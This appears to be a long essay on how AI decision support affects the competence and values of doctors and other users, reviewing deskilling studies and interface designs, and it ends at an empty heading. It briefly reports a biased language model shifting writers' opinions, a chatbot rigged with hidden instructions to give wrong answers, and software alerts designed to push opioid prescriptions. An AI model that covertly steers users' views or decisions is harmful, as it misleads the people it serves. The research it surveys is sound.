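In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) focus on self-governance, which they regard as common ground between rival accounts of autonomy. They examine how decision support affects the self-governance of decision-makers within a single domain. Most earlier work had studied the people affected by decisions, such as job applicants.

Buijsman and colleagues divide self-governance in a domain into competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to make informed judgements in that domain. Authenticity means that the values behind those judgements are the person's own and do not come from distortion or illegitimate outside influence. Someone can lose either in one domain and keep it everywhere else. Buijsman and colleagues don't regard every loss as harmful. A programmer who can no longer write code alone, but produces better code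 with an assistant, may have made a good exchange.

A system can reduce a user's competence immediately, because it rarely gives a sign that it is failing. A broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and pause it, but a wrong risk score looks the same as a right one. So the user can't tell when to rely on the system and when to stop and think, and her feeling of certainty becomes a bad guide. Competence can also decline over years, as people stop practising what the system does for them.

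Authenticity is at risk when the user's values change without her noticing. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change of values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased for or against it. The writers tended to adopt the model's view, both in their text and in the opinions they gave the researchers afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't.

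People also absorb values from colleagues without noticing, and we don't usually call junior doctors inauthentic for it. But a junior doctor works with several seniors who disagree with one another, which gives her a chance to notice what she is picking up. One vendor's ranking, by contrast, may influence thousands of doctors in the same direction.

| Threat | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| The user can't tell when the system is failing | Warnings that give a reason for doubt, for example that this patient is unlike those in the training data |
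| The user's main job is correcting the system | Separate tasks for person and system |
| Skills fade or never develop | Regular practice without the system |
| Values change unnoticed | Friction, meaning small obstacles that prompt reflection, and systems that adapt to the user's values |

NarxCare, an American program that estimates whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers may be addicted, shows why warnings matter. It examines the patient's record of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet, so its estimate may be wrong. A second program could alert the doctor to this by highlighting prescriptions from vets. But doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. A warning doesn't help much if the doctor is afraid to act on it, so competence also depends on having options.

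The best evidence for separate tasks comes from a Swedish study of breast screening by Dembrower and colleagues. One radiologist and one program read each mammogram independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. Together they found more cancers with less work. The radiologist never saw the program's opinion while reading, so she kept practising the whole skill. The other measures have less support. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test the warnings, the friction, and the training designed for work with AI. Adaptive systems are also risky because a program that adapts to a doctor's values may adapt to her prejudices too.

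### Six years of rankings

In a hypothetical case, an oncologist treats older patients with advanced cancer. Her hospital buys a program that ranks treatments by expected survival. The estimates are accurate, she may choose any treatment, and nobody tracks how often she departs from the ranking.

In the first year, the doctor ranks the treatments herself before opening the list. One patient, a retired violin teacher of 78, could have chemotherapy, with an expected 26 months to live, or tablets, with an expected 23. The chemotherapy often numbs patients' fingers. The doctor asks what the patient most wants to do with her time, learns that she plays in a quartet every Thursday, and recommends the tablets. That year the doctor departs from the list's ranking for 30 in 100 patients.

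Her own order usually matches the program's, so in the second year she stops working it out, which saves ten minutes per patient. She then has less reason to read new trials closely. By the sixth year she would struggle to estimate survival by herself, and if a faulty update doubled one of the figures, she probably wouldn't notice.

Her idea of a good treatment changes as well. The list shows months of survival but not whether a patient will still be able to play in a quartet. Whenever she recommends the second item, patients ask why they can't have the first, and the appointment overruns. She begins to call the first item "the best treatment", and asks about the patient's life after recommending it instead of before. In the sixth year, a 78-year-old pianist gets the chemotherapy. The doctor now departs from the ranking for 4 patients in 100, and sincerely believes she recommends what is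 best for each patient.

Nobody forced any of these decisions, and each patient consented. An auditor who read any one file would find the choice defensible, and would notice the change only by comparing files from different years.

The change may even be an improvement. Perhaps the doctor used to assume too readily that old people don't want chemotherapy, and the program corrected her. The hospital could show her the two figures, along with the violin teacher's and the pianist's files, and ask what she thinks. There is good reason to regard the new values as hers if she says she used to be too cautious and can explain why, but not if she is dismayed. This test is imperfect because she judges the change by values that may have changed too, and Buijsman and colleagues admit that it can be hard to tell afterwards which values are authentic. A note she wrote in the first year about what she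 asks patients and why would give her a more reliable record to compare with her current views.

### Do people lose skills?

Researchers have looked for skill loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

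Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. All of these examinations were done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and calls the result an early signal, because other things may have changed over those six months.

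*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. Chance could produce the same pattern, since a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three.

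Sánchez found no other direct evidence, but a Norwegian trial had appeared in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the two countries' rates aren't directly comparable.

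| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

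The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had well over a year to improve anyway, which could hide some harm, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. So a loss of skill in colonoscopy is possible, but nobody has established it.

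Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that AI can make people learn less. Shen and Tamkin, at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a coding task with an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* reports that those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a later quiz, against 67 percent for the others. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who used AI for reading problems and then lost access to it solved 76 percent of the last three, against 89 percent for people who never had it. Both experiments measured short-term effects on new or unfamiliar tasks, so they don't show what happens to a surgeon with 20 years' experience.

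How people use the help also seems to matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI lowered pupils' later unaided results, but a tutor designed to guide them removed most of the harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that greater independent effort on logic puzzles was associated with greater gains in ability. The participants chose when to ask for help, so the effort may not have caused the gains.

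Users may not notice that they need practice. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a board game without the AI that had helped them earlier. They rated their success higher than people who had never had help, although they had not reliably played better. Employers who want to know how well staff work without the AI therefore have to test them rather than rely on their self-ratings.

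Some lost skills don't matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery couldn't open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can treat many of those complications without open surgery. Buijsman and colleagues accept that people lost mental arithmetic skills to calculators, but add that calculators are far more reliable than AI systems and that serious calculator errors are easier to spot.

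### Losing moral skill

The oncologist's failure to ask about music differs from a technical loss like missing an adenoma. Philosophers such as Shannon Vallor have warned of moral deskilling, in which people who hand over moral decisions lose the practical judgement to make them well. This is plausible, because people who stop making hard choices get less practice at them.

There is little direct evidence on how decision-support systems affect users' ethical reasoning. *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making* (Poszler and Lange, 2024) reviews the literature and postulates how different kinds of system would affect users, but it does not test those effects. The social media experiment measured changes of opinion, which can happen without any decline in reasoning. The colonoscopy studies don't measure ethical reasoning, because finding a polyp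 requires attention and a trained eye but no view about what a patient should value.

Ethical deskilling is also harder to measure, because experts often disagree about the right answer. Researchers could measure what people notice. They might give oncologists ten written cases, each containing a detail that should affect the decision, such as that the patient cares for a disabled son and can't spend a week in hospital. They would count how many of these details each doctor raised without prompting, then repeat the test with new cases three years later. Similar doctors who had no ranking program would take both tests for comparison. If only the program's users raised fewer details the second time, that would be good evidence of ethical deskilling. Until someone does such a study, a hospital has reason to watch for ethical deskilling but should not treat it as proven.

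### Defaults and nudges

A default is what happens if the user changes nothing, and a nudge is a design that makes one choice more likely without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. Neither removes options, but both can affect whether the user governs herself.

Suppose the oncologist's order form already has a tick beside an anti-sickness drug that she nearly always prescribes with chemotherapy. The tick saves her time and protects patients when she is tired. If the hospital told her exactly how it worked, she would want to keep it. Now suppose the form also has a tick beside the top-ranked treatment. She can remove it just as easily, but this default fills in the answer to a question she ought to consider for each patient.

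A designer can therefore ask whether the user would approve of the default once she knew how it worked and why it was there. Secrecy suggests that she would not. In 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, which made medical-records software, would pay $145 million to settle investigations into conduct that included taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer. The company had taken money to design on-screen alerts that would increase prescriptions. The alerts depended on doctors mistaking them for medical advice.

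Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires a bad intention. Some stress what the manipulator intends, while others also count carelessness about whether an influence helps people see what reasons they have. On the second view, a vendor who preselects the top treatment merely to save doctors clicks may be manipulating them without meaning to.

Friction can push users towards the system's advice, as it does when the bank demands a written defence of some loans. If the oncologist has to write one line about the patient's main aim whichever treatment she chooses, the extra work favours neither treatment and makes her think about the patient. It would still be a nuisance for a routine prescription, so designers should require it only for decisions where patients' aims differ.

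### A human-like voice

A system that writes "I'm worried about this patient" may affect its user differently from one that displays "estimated risk: 31 percent". *Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) argues that conversation, emotional language and a personality lead people to overestimate what a system understands, and can guide their behaviour in ways they find hard to notice or question.

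In 2017 Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of gender-based violence, launched Little Window, a chatbot that directed people to information on its website. Chayn withdrew it in April 2020 after finding from the chat logs that many distressed users believed they were talking to a person, despite notices to the contrary. In 2025 it released Survivor AI, which helps people write requests to have intimate images removed from online platforms. Survivor AI does not hold a conversation, but lists the steps in advance and shows which ones use a language model. Chayn still wanted the tool to have some warmth, so it used calming colours.

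This is a case study, and nobody compared how survivors fared with the two tools, which also do different jobs. One author helped lead a working group on Chayn's AI framework. The chat logs are still good evidence that a notice may not correct the impression an interface creates.

Conversation can also support a user's aims. The oncologist might type "why not the tablets?" and get a comparison that would have taken her 20 minutes to find. She needs ordinary language for this, but the program doesn't have to express concern or claim to know her patient. If it wrote "I'd hate to see her lose those three months", it would argue for chemotherapy by suggesting sympathy it may not have, without telling the oncologist anything new about the treatment.

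### Should a system help users reason morally?

Designers might try to build systems that strengthen moral judgement instead of weakening it. In *News relating to the UTEM Project* (2024), the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich announced a research brief by Franziska Poszler and Isadora De Angeli with ten recommendations to "foster human ethical decision-making". In its summary, IEAI warns that people who take ethical advice from AI may in the long term become less able to reflect for themselves, and says that systems should preserve or ideally enhance this ability.

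Poszler and Lange distinguish process-oriented from outcome-oriented support. In the violin teacher's case, a process-oriented program might ask the doctor what the patient fears most and whether anyone else depends on her, while an outcome-oriented program would recommend the tablets. The questions leave more of the work to the doctor, so they should better preserve the doctor's judgement, but this remains a hypothesis.

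Virtue ethics offers a fuller account of what to support. Gorichanaz (2022), in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, introduces it to human-computer interaction through seven practices that Vallor identified in the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions:

- learning to act well by doing it repeatedly
- understanding one's relationships and roles
- examining oneself
- choosing and pursuing one's own goals
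- noticing what matters morally in a situation
- choosing well among the available options
- extending concern to others

Gorichanaz wants designers to help people practise courage, and rejects the idea of a "courageous algorithm". The oncologist's program could help with moral attention by asking about the patient's aims before it shows the ranking. It could help with self-examination by showing her twice a year how her choices have changed. Acting well also takes practice, so the program shouldn't always draft her explanation when patients ask why they can't have the top-ranked treatment.

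Designers still have to choose which virtues to encourage. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis et al., 2025) draws its virtues from Catholic Social Teaching and identifies seven reusable designs for social media. The 24 technology researchers and practitioners interviewed for the paper generally thought that the designs embodied the intended virtues, but their opinions don't show that anyone who used the designs became more virtuous. An openly religious list has an advantage over a supposedly neutral one, because users can see where it comes from and disagree.

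Respecting users' autonomy is easier for a hospital than for a social media company, because doctors have already accepted professional duties such as honesty and respect for patients' wishes. A program that helps them meet those duties doesn't impose outside values on them. It should mostly ask questions and point out facts that the doctor has missed. It may also offer a moral argument if she requests one. She can consider it without giving up her autonomy, as she can a colleague's advice, provided that she examines the argument and can still reject it. However, doctors can start answering the program's questions out of habit. If a doctor enters "quality of life" every time without reflecting, the hospital should remove the question or change it.

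### When the user's autonomy costs the patient

Patients may object that they need good treatment more than they need an autonomous doctor, and the two can conflict. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Written cases somewhat overstate a model's ability, because a person has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. Still, the doctors would have scored higher on these cases if they had deferred to the model.

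The objection is right that a doctor makes treatment decisions on the patient's behalf, not for her own sake as she may when choosing how to live her own life. If everyone agrees on the aim, such as finding cancers without more false alarms, and good trials show that using a system achieves it better, her wish to work without the system counts for very little.

People often disagree about the aim. The ranking that puts chemotherapy first is accurate about survival, but the violin teacher would rather have 23 months with her quartet than 26 without it. A doctor who always followed the ranking would make a worse decision by her standards. The doctor's ability to notice her aims and depart from the list helps protect her own autonomy. The same is true of a doctor's ability to see that a patient bought opioids for a dog. In both cases, the patient benefits from the user's competence and freedom.

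Practice without the system raises the conflict again, because the patients examined during practice go without the AI's help. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy trial in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, mostly by finding small adenomas. At those rates, a doctor who did 100 examinations without AI for practice would miss adenomas in about 14 patients who would have had one found with AI. If the practice prevented a loss of skill as large as the Polish one, six patients in every 100, it would make up for those misses only if the AI were also unavailable for about 240 other examinations. In a hospital where the system rarely breaks down, the practice would do more harm than good. It might not harm the patients of doctors like the experienced Norwegians, whose detection rate didn't rise with AI.

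*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a 2026 position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve doctors' independent reasoning. Doctors can do much of this practice on recorded examinations and old cases, where a mistake harms nobody. With current patients, they can make their own assessment first, as the triage nurses could, and then check the system. If a hospital wants doctors to treat current patients without a system known to help, it should ask those patients first.

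## Which interfaces keep users judging for themselves?

After the practice cases, a doctor or nurse returns to current patients with the system's advice on screen. Designers have tried to keep users thinking by adding reasons, percentages, delays and questions to the advice. Almost any of these additions will make people disagree with the system more often, but disagreeing helps only when the system is wrong. To compare interfaces, researchers therefore need to know how often users accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

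### Two acceptance rates

Two rates describe how a nurse uses the hospital's triage tool:

- *c* is the share of correct recommendations that she accepts.
- *w* is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts.

With perfectly appropriate reliance, the nurse would accept all right advice (*c* = 1) and no wrong advice (*w* = 0). Researchers call a high *w* overreliance and a low *c* underreliance. If the two rates are equal, she accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. A hospital that only counts overrides would not notice this, because it can happen at any override rate.

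In an invented example, the tool recommends the right level for 85 percent of patients. A nurse who rejects a recommendation assesses the patient afresh, and may end up choosing the same level as the tool. Suppose she then gets it right half the time if the tool was right, and 70 percent of the time if it was wrong. The accuracy of the nurse and the tool together is

accuracy = 0.85 × (c + 0.5 × (1 − c)) + 0.15 × 0.7 × (1 − w).

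Over 4,000 patients, the tool is right about 3,400 and wrong about 600. Three versions of the screen might have these results:

| Screen | *c* | *w* | Patients given the right level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.95 | 0.8 | 3,399 | 85.0% |
| Adds doubt mainly when the tool is wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3,482 | 87.1% |
| Adds doubt whether the tool is right or wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3,312 | 82.8% |

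When the screen shows only the recommendation, the nurse is no more accurate than the tool alone, which is right 85 percent of the time. With either of the other two screens, she accepts wrong advice half as often, but one of them also makes her reject so much correct advice that patients would do better if she always followed the tool.

When *c* falls by one percentage point, the nurse reassesses 34 more patients the tool got right, and gets 17 of them wrong. When *w* falls by one point, she reassesses six more patients it got wrong, and gets about four of them right. So making her doubt the tool more improves accuracy only if *w* falls more than four times as far as *c*.

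That ratio depends on the tool and on the nurse, so the same screen can improve one nurse's decisions and make another's worse. If the tool were right 95 percent of the time, *w* would have to fall nearly 14 times as far as *c*. If, instead, a very experienced nurse still chose the right level 90 percent of the time after rejecting correct advice, doubting the tool would do so little harm that even an equal fall in both rates would help.

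Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. The screen that adds doubt about everything causes 87 more mistakes than the plain one. A hospital might accept that if most of the extra mistakes meant seeing sprained ankles too early and the mistakes it prevented involved heart attacks.

The hospital can't calculate *c* and *w* from its ordinary records, because it often never learns which recommendations were right. It needs cases with known answers, like those in the simulated shift. *w* also includes nurses who would have made the same mistake without the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. It also describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The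 AI system's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the operator, so the 0.85 in the formula may also vary between users.

### Doctors with a wrong suggestion

Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The result shows how much influence an AI product can gain from ten correct suggestions. No real product was involved, though, and one that was wrong 12 times in 40 would probably lose its users' trust in time.

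Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested a working AI system with 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals, who checked 200 MRI scans of knees for a torn ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, at least 14 days apart, once with the system's diagnosis and once without. A random draw determined which came first.

The system raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. In 833 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who was wrong alone was right with the AI. In 132, a clinician who was right alone was wrong when shown a wrong AI diagnosis. These cases, which Wang and colleagues call misleading events, made up 45.5 percent of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the system. Some may not have been caused by the AI, since people who read a hard scan twice sometimes change their minds anyway.

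The published categories add up to an accuracy of about 91 percent for the system, so the clinicians and the system together did better than either alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that such a gain is unusual. The clinicians were right in 99 percent of readings when the system was right, and still right in two thirds when it was wrong. They already knew how to read a knee scan, so they could often tell when to reject the system's diagnosis.

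The clinicians were worse at judging their own behaviour. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the AI had misled them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which software developers also misjudged AI's effect on them. They took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 percent faster.

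Warnings don't reliably keep users alert. The researchers had told the clinicians in the knee study not to rely completely on the system and had shown them examples of its errors. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

### Cognitive surrender

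Language models give advice on almost anything, in fluent prose, and users can choose whether to ask. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton business school, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen might cost €11 together, with the notebook costing €10 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs €1, but it costs 50 cents.

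In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, in both cases with a short justification. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Two more experiments added a time limit, or a bonus together with immediate feedback. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed it at these rates:

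| Condition | *c* | *w* |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender: adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over a defined task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. Across the three experiments, people accepted the chatbot's answer in 73.2 percent of the consultations where it was wrong, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7 percent, people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, and in 7.1 percent they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

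"Surrender" is too strong a word for what these figures show. Shaw and Nave infer a lack of scrutiny from the final answer, but someone may check an argument and find it convincing. Many people would also have given the chatbot's wrong answer without its help, since those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is therefore a fairer measure of the harm than the 79.8 percent who followed wrong advice. Participants were not foolish to trust the chatbot, since they had no reason to think it was wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

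The effect on confidence is more worrying. People using the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar problem among clinicians who diagnosed autism with an AI system. They were right in 62.5 percent of cases when the system was right and 40.0 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy. Users who feel equally sure whether the system is right or wrong have no cue to check its answers.

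The bonus and feedback led people to accept more correct advice and much less wrong advice. If the triage nurses changed in the same way, their accuracy in the invented example would rise from 81.8 to 86.1 percent. We can't tell from the experiment whether the bonus or the feedback had more effect. A hospital would do better to try the feedback, since paying nurses for each correct triage level could tempt them to avoid difficult patients. The hospital can't tell a nurse within seconds whether she was right, but it could show her each week what happened to the patients she had sent to the back of the queue.

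### Answers or instructions

A chatbot could help with the notebook puzzle by explaining how to set up the equation instead of giving the answer. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbot help that gave only instructions, only answers, or both.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his finding that help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

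This resembles the mammography study, where ten correct suggestions preceded the wrong ones. A short trial can therefore favour the wrong interface. A hospital that tests the triage tool for one week may find that direct answers are fastest and cause few mistakes, because the nurses are still alert. It should test them again after several months. Even then, direct answers would be better suited to some tasks, such as helping a patient who can't breathe.

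### Explanations

An interface with explanations shows the nurse "Level 4" and, below it, the main reasons, such as a normal pulse, no fever and no chest pain. For an image, she might see a heatmap, which colours the areas that most affected the result. Designers hoped that people would notice when the reasons were bad.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 on tasks where people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so *c* and *w* both rose. This is understandable, because a list of plausible reasons can accompany a wrong level as easily as a right one, and most people find advice more convincing when it comes with reasons.

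Explanations can still reduce overreliance. Spatola cites work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has something to gain from checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied this with mazes. If a program highlights its route through a large maze, a person can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much easier than finding a route.

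The triage tool's designers can apply the same test to each reason they display. "No chest pain" is a useful reason because the nurse can check it in seconds by asking the patient, and may find that he does have chest pain. "Similar to 212 earlier patients" may describe the calculation just as accurately, but she would have to open 212 files to check it.

### Stated uncertainty

The nurse might instead see "Level 4, 62 percent certain". This can help her see which patients' levels to question, but only if the percentages are calibrated, so that levels marked 62 percent certain are right about 62 percent of the time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds a 52 percent chance that a bone marrow cell is a plasma cell, a type doctors count to help diagnose a blood cancer, and a 48 percent chance that it is something else.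 If the screen says only "plasma cell", the pathologist can't tell this near coin toss from a clear case. Gitau adds that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

Much depends on the quality of the percentages. Suppose the triage tool marks 1,000 of the 4,000 patients as uncertain, and the nurse assesses all of them from scratch but accepts the tool's triage levels for the other 3,000.

- If the marked group contains 450 of the tool's 600 mistakes, she and the tool give 3,440 patients the right level, which is 86.0 percent.
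- If the marks are no better than chance, the group contains only 150 of the mistakes. Then 3,080 patients get the right level, which is 77.0 percent.

A bad uncertainty display can do more harm than none, and the benefit of a good one depends on what the user can add. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people trust a model more when it was more likely to be right, but this did not by itself improve their decisions. To make better decisions, people also needed knowledge that the model lacked.

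The knee clinicians saw a confidence figure with every diagnosis, and a colour indicating its strength. Wang and colleagues had calculated the figures from more than 2,000 earlier scans. The 132 misleading events happened despite these figures, but because nobody used the system without them, the study can't show whether they prevented more. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch recommends showing the probability of each output, but he has yet to test this.

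### Withholding doubtful advice

A stricter option is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Clinicians reading the knee scans were less accurate with the system than without it when it put the probability of a torn ligament between roughly 5 and 53 percent. Wang and colleagues proposed withholding the diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and estimated that this would cut misleading events by 41.7 percent.

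They calculated the figure by replacing the clinicians' assisted answers in that zone with their own unassisted answers. No clinician used the altered system. The researchers also chose the zone and estimated the benefit from the same readings, which tends to overstate the benefit for new patients. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* describes a related method for emergency triage, in which a second model decides which predictions to hide. Its tests used simulated decisions instead of real clinicians.

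Real users might behave differently. A nurse who knows that the tool hides its doubtful levels may trust the visible ones more than she should. She may also infer something from a blank. Both are reasons to run a trial before relying on the estimates.

### Deciding first

Under this arrangement, the nurse chooses a level before seeing the tool's, and may then change her choice. This gives her practice and records the data needed to count corrections and misleading events.

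In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists using an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing its advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They found the AI less useful but, surprisingly, did not take longer over the task.

That is doubt about all advice, which lowers *c* as well as *w*. It probably arises because people defend an answer once they have committed to it. Whether the doubt helps depends on the numbers in the formula. Experienced clinicians like those who read the knee scans have little to lose from it, but a new nurse who is right only half the time without the tool could easily do worse. A hospital might reduce the problem by having the nurse note what she has observed, but not choose a level, before she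 sees the tool's level. Making the notes would require her to look at the patient, and she would have less to defend than if she had chosen a level. Nobody seems to have compared these two versions.

### Other forms of cognitive forcing

Deciding first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means an interface that interrupts quick acceptance and requires some thought. The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who in 2021 gave 199 people the task of making pictured meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. They compared three kinds of forcing:

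- The person decided first and could then revise the decision.
- The person had to wait before the AI system's suggestion appeared.
- The person saw the suggestion only after asking for it.

People followed wrong suggestions less often with cognitive forcing than with screens that only displayed the suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The experiment is five years old and tested members of the public on an unfamiliar task, so it is weak evidence of how a nurse would react to a delay on her fortieth patient of the night.

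The interface can also ask a question. Heikkilä's *A chatbot that asks questions could help you* describes a study by Danry and colleagues (2023) that aimed to make users engage more actively with a chatbot's statements. The researchers asked 204 people to judge whether politically divisive statements were logically valid. Some saw an explanation of the flaw, while others saw the same information as a question, roughly "If one immigrant committed a crime, does it follow that most do?" People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who got explanations.

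Because the AI in that experiment was always correct, the results show that questions help people absorb good advice but provide no evidence about *w*. A misleading question, such as asking a nurse whether a patient's chest pain might just be anxiety, could lead her astray as easily as a misleading statement. She might even find it harder to reject, since she would believe she had reached the answer herself.

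### Evidence for and against each option

All these techniques give users a recommendation and then try to make them question it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that designers should often leave the recommendation out. In what he calls evaluative AI, the user names the possibilities she is considering, and the system gives her evidence for and against each.

The triage nurse might suspect a heart attack in a man with chest pain. She selects it, and the screen lists what supports the idea and what counts against it. One way to calculate such a list uses the weight of evidence:

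weight = log₁₀ (P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)).

In this invented example, 40 percent of chest-pain patients with a heart attack are sweating, compared with 10 percent of those without one. The ratio is 4 and the weight is 0.6, so sweating supports a heart attack. A normal first heart tracing occurs in 10 percent of patients with a heart attack and 60 percent of the others, so its weight is about −0.8. If the two signs are independent, the nurse can add the weights to get about −0.2, which is slight evidence against a heart attack. She may still send the man straight through, because missing a heart attack is far worse than checking a healthy heart. The tool leaves that judgement to her, whereas a recommended level would already include it.

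Le, Miller and colleagues tested an approach of this kind in 2024. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. But they rejected or missed good guidance slightly more often than the recommendation group. The results are promising, but a few experiments by the method's developers are not enough to recommend it for a hospital.

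Evaluative AI has limits that a larger trial wouldn't remove. It works only if the right possibility is on the list, so a nurse who never thinks of a burst blood vessel will see evidence only about other conditions. The system can suggest possibilities, but their order then acts as an implicit recommendation. People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. The method takes time too, so it suits an oncologist with 20 minutes for one patient better than a recruiter with a day for 1,000 applications.

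### What overseers want on their screens

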